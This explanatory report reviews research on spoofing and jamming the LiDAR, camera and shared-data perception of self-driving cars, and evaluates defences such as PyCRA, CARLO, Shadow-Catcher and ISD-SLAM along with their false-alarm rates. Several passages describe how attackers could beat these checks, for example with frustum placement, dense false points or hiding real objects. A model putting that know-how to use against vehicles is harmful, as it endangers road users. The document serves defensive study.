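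Capraru and colleagues argue that rain makes attacks easier. Real cars return fewer points in rain, so a ghost with few points looks less suspicious. A wet road also leaves large gaps in the scan, which disrupts defences that look for an object's shadow. Heavy rain removed more than 90% of the points on the road at 12 metres and beyond. But rain shortens the distance from which an attacker can pick up the LiDAR's signal.

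The simulation only partly supports the claim that attackers need fewer points to create a false object in rain. With a VLP-16 LiDAR and a false car 10 to 20 metres away, the attack needed 20 points in every kind of weather, including clear air. At 20 to 24 metres, as few as two points sometimes worked in rain. In heavy rain at that distance, however, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time, and the detector found a real car only 20% of the time, down from 100% in clear air. These figures use the study's most lenient definition of a detection.

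The simulation did not include wet roads, and nobody has repeated the 60 km/h laser experiment in rain. There is good evidence that rain reduces the information a LiDAR collects, but little evidence on whether rain would make a real attack more or less likely to succeed.

### The record on public roads

No laser or projection attack on a car's sensors in public traffic appears to have been recorded up to early December 2026, apart from researchers' own demonstrations. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. If attacks happened at random and at a constant rate, having none in that distance would suggest, with 95% confidence, fewer than one in every 90 million miles.

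That calculation also assumes that somebody would notice an attack and report it, but infrared laser light is invisible, and the result might look like an ordinary software error. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant.

Soon after Waymo began its service in Denver in September 2026, a man started blocking its cars with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that the man's car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival rideshare company. His motive is unknown. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, puts the cost to Waymo at about $2,000 and says prosecutors declined to bring charges because there was no damage.

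The cars correctly detected real cones, and the man took advantage of their rule against driving past them. The case is evidence that some people want to interfere with robotaxis and can do so without a laser. Someone who only wants to stop a car has little reason to build equipment that tracks its LiDAR. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might instead want to damage the reputation of self-driving technology by making it appear to fail by itself.

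Cars also make such mistakes with no attacker present. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Drivers also report "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no visible reason. A shadow, a bridge or a software fault could cause this without anyone projecting an image. To attribute such an event to an attack, investigators would need evidence of the false signal, such as the raw sensor data or the equipment that produced the signal.

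## What can justify trusting a sensor reading

Trusting a sensor reading requires evidence that an attacker could not easily have produced. Researchers have looked for such evidence in the origin of the signal, the physics of the scene, the appearance of the object and agreement with other sources. A passed self-test is not enough, because a LiDAR that accepts a false pulse is working normally. Neither is a high confidence score from the detector, since Cao and colleagues designed false points in 2019 to raise that score.

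### Challenging the source of a signal

PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication) is a defence for sensors that emit a signal and measure what comes back. As *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) explains, the sensor briefly stops emitting at random moments. The object it measures can only reflect, so the received signal should die away. If a signal keeps arriving, somebody else is sending it.

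An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting too, but no equipment can stop instantly, so PyCRA checks for the attacker's signal during the delay. The sensor's own emitter also takes time to fade, so PyCRA predicts that fading with a mathematical model of the sensor and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. In one example, the attacker's equipment went quiet 15 times as fast as the sensor's, but the signal left after the subtraction still revealed the attack.

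Repeating the challenge makes it harder to escape. If each challenge exposes the attacker with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that K challenges expose the attacker at least once is

1 − (1 − α)^K

With α at only 1%, 300 challenges give a 95% chance of detection.

Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic sensor of the kind that measures wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. In more than 30 experiments, it reliably detected false signals that took a fifth of a millisecond or longer to fade. They surveyed commercial coils and found that the signal from any coil powerful enough for the attack would take much longer to fade.

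Shoukry and colleagues expected the method to work for optical sensors and radar too. Shin and colleagues objected in 2017 that it suits neither LiDAR nor radar, because it assumes a fixed path between the emitter and the receiver. A model can predict the signal a wheel sensor should receive because the sensor always faces the same toothed ring. But a LiDAR faces a new scene with every pulse, and the echo may come from any distance.

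The attacker's delay also reveals much less in a LiDAR, because real echoes arrive after a delay too, and a slow reply only makes the false point appear farther away. An attacker who sends light only in reply to the LiDAR's pulses would send none when the LiDAR stops firing. Varied firing times and marked pulses, which some newer LiDARs use, make false points harder to place. But Shin and colleagues noted that even a random code in each pulse would not stop an attacker from copying the pulse and creating points farther away than the attacking equipment.

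Cameras cannot use this kind of challenge at all, because they emit nothing.

### Recovering real echoes from a flooded LiDAR

A LiDAR's raw signal contains other evidence of where the light came from. For each measurement, the sensor records how the strength of the returning light changes over time. It normally picks out a peak, converts it to a distance and discards the rest. When an attacker floods the LiDAR with rapid pulses, the strongest peak usually comes from the attacker, but the weaker real echo is still in the recording.

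*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes PULSAR-Net, software that recovers these echoes. It uses the fact that many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once in slightly different directions. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so all the receivers record the same pattern of false pulses, but real echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different part of the scene. A neural network marks the pulses that look like the attacker's, and the software removes them before finding the peak.

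A simple method, subtracting the average of the recordings from each one, recovered at most 46% of the affected points in simulated attacks. PULSAR-Net recovered at least 82% when the LiDAR fired four or more lasers together.

Working with a major supplier, the researchers then built a LiDAR that could output the full recordings, and flooded it with a real laser. They labelled 3,106 vehicles 3 to 59 metres away. The detectors found almost nothing without PULSAR-Net, but with it the best detector recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to about 30 km/h.

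These are strong results against an attack that neither varied firing times nor marked pulses had reliably stopped, especially since the network was trained only on simulated attacks. However, the defense needs a LiDAR that outputs data most LiDARs discard, and the 73% has no baseline because the researchers could not repeat the drives without the attack. They also counted only vehicles, not pedestrians, who return fewer points.

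### The gap behind a solid object

An attacker who can imitate the LiDAR's light may not be able to imitate every effect a real object has on a scan. A solid object blocks the laser, so the area behind it contains no points. A ghost made of a few dozen false points lets most of the beams through, so the LiDAR still measures the road behind it.

Sun and colleagues used this difference in CARLO, a defence that checks each vehicle the detector reports. It divides the vehicle's box into small cells and finds those that laser beams have crossed, which must be empty. In a real car, the beams stop at the bodywork, so most of the interior stays unmeasured, while a ghost's box is mostly empty space. This calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, which is too slow for driving, so CARLO first uses a quicker test that counts the points behind the box. It runs the slow calculation only in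 unclear cases, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

CARLO cut the average success rate of the 2020 ghost-vehicle attack from about 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were fake, and the real vehicles it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues also tried attacks designed with knowledge of CARLO, and these failed.

A second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), is built into the detector itself. Seen from the LiDAR's position, a partly hidden car appears right next to whatever is hiding it. SVF gives this front view to a neural network that scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the detector uses the scores along with the points. False points that had deceived Apollo scored below 0.08 on average, compared with about 0.73 for points on real vehicles. SVF reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.3%, but it requires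 retraining the detector and made the detector slightly less accurate. Two earlier designs that also used the front view gave no protection, because their networks relied mostly on other views of the data.

CARLO works poorly for pedestrians and cyclists, who return few points even when real. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) instead examined the gap in the points behind an object, called its shadow. They first checked KITTI scans by hand and found shadows behind 597 of 607 real objects. Their software predicts where the shadow should be and looks for points inside it. It gives the most weight to points close behind the object or near the middle of the shadow, because stray points are common at the edges. In tests it detected 94% of ghosts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects.

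Hallyburton and colleagues had no source code for the three defences, so they rebuilt them all and tested them again. They also tried the frustum attack, which places false points in line with a real car.

| Defence | Original result | Repeat test against ghosts close to the car | Frustum attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Attack success fell to 5.5% | Similar result | More than 99% |
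| SVF | Attack success fell to 2.3% | Similar result | 90% |
| Shadow-Catcher | Detected 94% of ghosts | Much weaker result | 58% to 91% |

The last column gives figures for four fusion algorithms, except for SVF, which was tested on PointPillars. In the same tests, Shadow-Catcher rejected between 64% and 97% of the real objects that the fusion algorithms had detected, which would make it unusable in a car.

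Part of the difference may come from the rebuilt version, but Hallyburton and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the original figures. Shadow-Catcher's designers chose its settings using the same data they tested it on. They also gave it the true position of each object's box, which a car on the road doesn't have. A small error in the box moves the predicted shadow, so that ordinary road points fall inside it. The repeat tests are therefore the better guide to how Shadow-Catcher would perform in a car.

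These checks are less reliable at longer distances because LiDAR points are more spread out there. At 30 metres, CARLO was little better than guessing against an attacker who could spoof 200 points. CARLO's original tests used only ghosts 5 to 8 metres away. An attacker could start a ghost far away and move it closer, so that the tracker would already be following it by the time CARLO became reliable.

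Hau and colleagues put Shadow-Catcher's limit at about 10 metres. When a LiDAR keeps only one echo in each direction, every false point replaces the real point behind it, so an attacker with enough points creates a realistic shadow along with the ghost. They concede that no defence would work if the attacker could match the LiDAR's density of points. Four years later, Sato and colleagues produced more than 6,000 false points on a VLP-16. A real car 5 to 10 metres away returned about 2,000 points on average in KITTI, which used a LiDAR with four times as many beams. The attacker has therefore probably passed Shadow-Catcher's limit on the VLP-16.

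A check that rejects objects can also help an attacker hide a real one. Hallyburton and colleagues scattered false points behind real cars in recorded scans, so that the laser seemed to have passed through the cars. CARLO then discarded more than 40% of the real cars at 50 metres. Shadow-Catcher's designers had foreseen this kind of attack and added a second test to recognise it. They calculated that an attacker would need at least 200 extra points, the most anyone could produce in 2020, to defeat that test.

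Shadows can also reveal hidden objects, as Hau and Demetriou found in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022), but this approach fails if the attacker deletes all of an object's points.

### Telling a real object from a picture

A camera image has no gap behind an object to examine, but it contains other clues. Nassi and colleagues, who made a Tesla brake for a projected person, designed a detector for such phantoms called GhostBusters, which needs only the camera. It combines the outputs of four small neural networks that assess an object's reflected light, surroundings, surface and depth. For example, a stop sign in the corner of a hamburger advertisement has the wrong surroundings, and a sign projected onto a brick wall may show the pattern of the bricks.

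The detector correctly classified 99.4% of its targets in testing, with no false alarms. How much the lack of false alarms proves depends on how many examples the test included. If a test of 3,000 examples produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Unusual but real objects, such as a stop sign that a road worker holds in the middle of a lane, are the most likely to cause false alarms.

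The bigger objection is that a solid fake sign on a post beside the road could pass all four checks. A map could help show whether a speed limit sign is genuine, but it would be out of date at new roadworks.

### Comparing LiDAR with the car's own motion

Agreement between two sensors is a good reason to believe a reading only if an attacker would find it hard to fool both in the same way. A camera and a LiDAR both depend on light from the road ahead, whereas accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the car's own movement and need no signal from outside.

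*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, ISD-SLAM, that uses motion sensors to protect the car's estimate of its own position. Many self-driving systems calculate this position by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier ones, so false points can make the car appear to have moved when it hasn't. ISD-SLAM compares the LiDAR's estimates of direction and speed with those from the motion sensors. If the combined difference is too large, it discards the LiDAR's estimate and calculates the position from the motion sensors alone. When the attack ends, it restarts the LiDAR matching and joins the new path to the old one.

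In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the system detected 97% of the position errors that attacks caused. It uses sensors that most self-driving vehicles already have. However, Nagata and colleagues tuned the alarm settings in advance on simulated drives and say that choosing good settings for an unknown route remains difficult.

Motion sensors can replace the LiDAR only briefly, because their errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the error in position after t seconds is

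b × t² / 2

A hypothetical acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared would produce a position error of 29 centimetres after 3.4 seconds. Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a position error of that size could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. With wheel-speed sensors, the error grows more slowly, but an attacker can falsify their readings too. In a simulation by Shoukry and colleagues, such an attack made a car braking on ice skid off the road. However, an attacker would have to place a device close to the wheel as well as aim a laser at the sensor on the roof.

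ISD-SLAM's bigger limitation is that it protects only the car's estimate of its own position. A ghost vehicle 10 metres ahead may not disrupt the matching of the whole scan, and an accelerometer cannot detect pedestrians.

Nagata and colleagues mention two other defences, ADoPT and TC2, that protect object detection by checking whether successive scans are consistent. This check would catch a false object that appears suddenly or jumps several metres between scans. But an attacker who controls the false points can move them smoothly. In the frustum experiments, a tracker that rejected implausible jumps still accepted eight of ten false positions. Comparing scans works best against attackers who cannot control where their points appear, as is usually true with LiDARs that vary their firing times.

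### Reports from other vehicles

Another car's view of the road can help expose a false LiDAR reading, but it is less useful against a projected image, such as a pedestrian, because every camera on the street can see the projection. According to Nassi and colleagues, communication between vehicles might reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but would not eliminate them.

Sharing data also lets attackers target cars by sending false reports. This requires no laser, line of sight or knowledge of the car's sensors, and one message can reach every car in range. Digital signatures stop strangers from sending reports in another car's name, but they prove only who sent a report, so a car with a spoofed LiDAR would still sign its false report.

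A car could require several reports to agree, but then it has to know that they come from different vehicles. One attacker with five valid identities could outvote three cars sending accurate reports. The receiving car can guard against this by using shared reports only as a reason for caution. It might slow down when another car reports an obstacle, but it would never ignore an obstacle in its own sensor data because other cars report a clear road. A false report could still cause a traffic jam, but it could not make the car ignore a pedestrian its own sensors had detected.

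### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate check raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million reported objects is an attacker's ghost. A check catches 99% of ghosts and wrongly flags only one real object in 10,000. Out of 100 million objects, the results would be:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts | 100 | 99 |
| Real objects | 99,999,900 | About 10,000 |

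Only about 1% of the alarms are correct. In general, if a is the share of objects that are ghosts, d the share of ghosts that the check catches and f the share of real objects that it wrongly flags, the probability that an alarm is correct is

a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Catching more ghosts would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct, because d is already close to 1. For half the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the rate of attacks.

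A car that checks ten objects in each of ten scans per second makes 100 checks per second. If one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the car would have one every 100 seconds. At the 6.9% false alarm rate reported for Shadow-Catcher, it would have about seven per second, and only one alarm in roughly 73,000 would be correct.

An alarm is more likely to be correct where an attacker is at work. If one object in ten at a certain junction is a ghost, 99.9% of the alarms from the better check are correct. A car cannot directly tell whether an attacker is present, though a fleet operator might notice that many cars had raised alarms at the same place. The 96% accuracy of ISD-SLAM's alarms would not carry over to ordinary roads, where attacks are rarer than on the simulated course, which had attack devices at five locations.

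Shadow-Catcher's errors in consecutive scans are not independent. If they were, requiring an alarm in two scans in a row would cut the false alarms to one in 100 million. The false alarms typically came from a larger object behind the real one, which put points where the shadow should have been, and that object is still there in the next scan, a tenth of a second later. An independent kind of evidence, such as a radar echo, would help more than another scan.

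### What a car can do after an alarm

Because most alarms are false, a car shouldn't simply delete an object that fails a check. That would sometimes remove a real pedestrian, and CARLO's weakness shows that an attacker could cause this on purpose. Stopping at every alarm isn't safe either, since Sun and colleagues list both hard braking and a car frozen at traffic lights among an attacker's possible goals. If the car stops whenever it suspects an attack, an attacker can stop it with any interference that triggers the alarm, without creating a convincing ghost, so a better attack detector could make it easier to block a street.

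The closer a suspect object is, the less time a car has to find more evidence. At 50 km/h, the car can stop within 40 metres by braking at 2.4 m/s², which is fairly gentle. If it first spends a second looking for confirmation, it has to brake at 3.7 m/s², which is firm but well within its ability. If the object is 10 metres away, the car must immediately brake at 9.6 m/s², about the most that tyres can manage on a dry road. It should usually do so, even though the object may not be real. Attackers can exploit this by creating false objects close to the car.

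When the problem is a whole sensor rather than a single object, the car can slow to a speed at which its remaining sensors are enough. Suppose they can reliably detect a pedestrian only 10 metres away. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car could travel at no more than 30 km/h. That is acceptable in a residential street but dangerous on a motorway, where the car would have to leave the traffic lane. A driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver if the driver is paying attention, but a robotaxi has nobody to take over.

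The attacker gains least if the car can remove the false signal and keep driving. In tests of PyCRA on the wheel sensor, the software identified which part of the signal stayed too strong during the silences, discarded it and kept reporting the correct speed throughout the attack. This usually took 10 to 15 milliseconds, much longer than detection alone. PULSAR-Net does something similar for a flooded LiDAR, but in its driving tests about a quarter of the hidden vehicles were not recovered, so a car that relied on it would still need to slow down.
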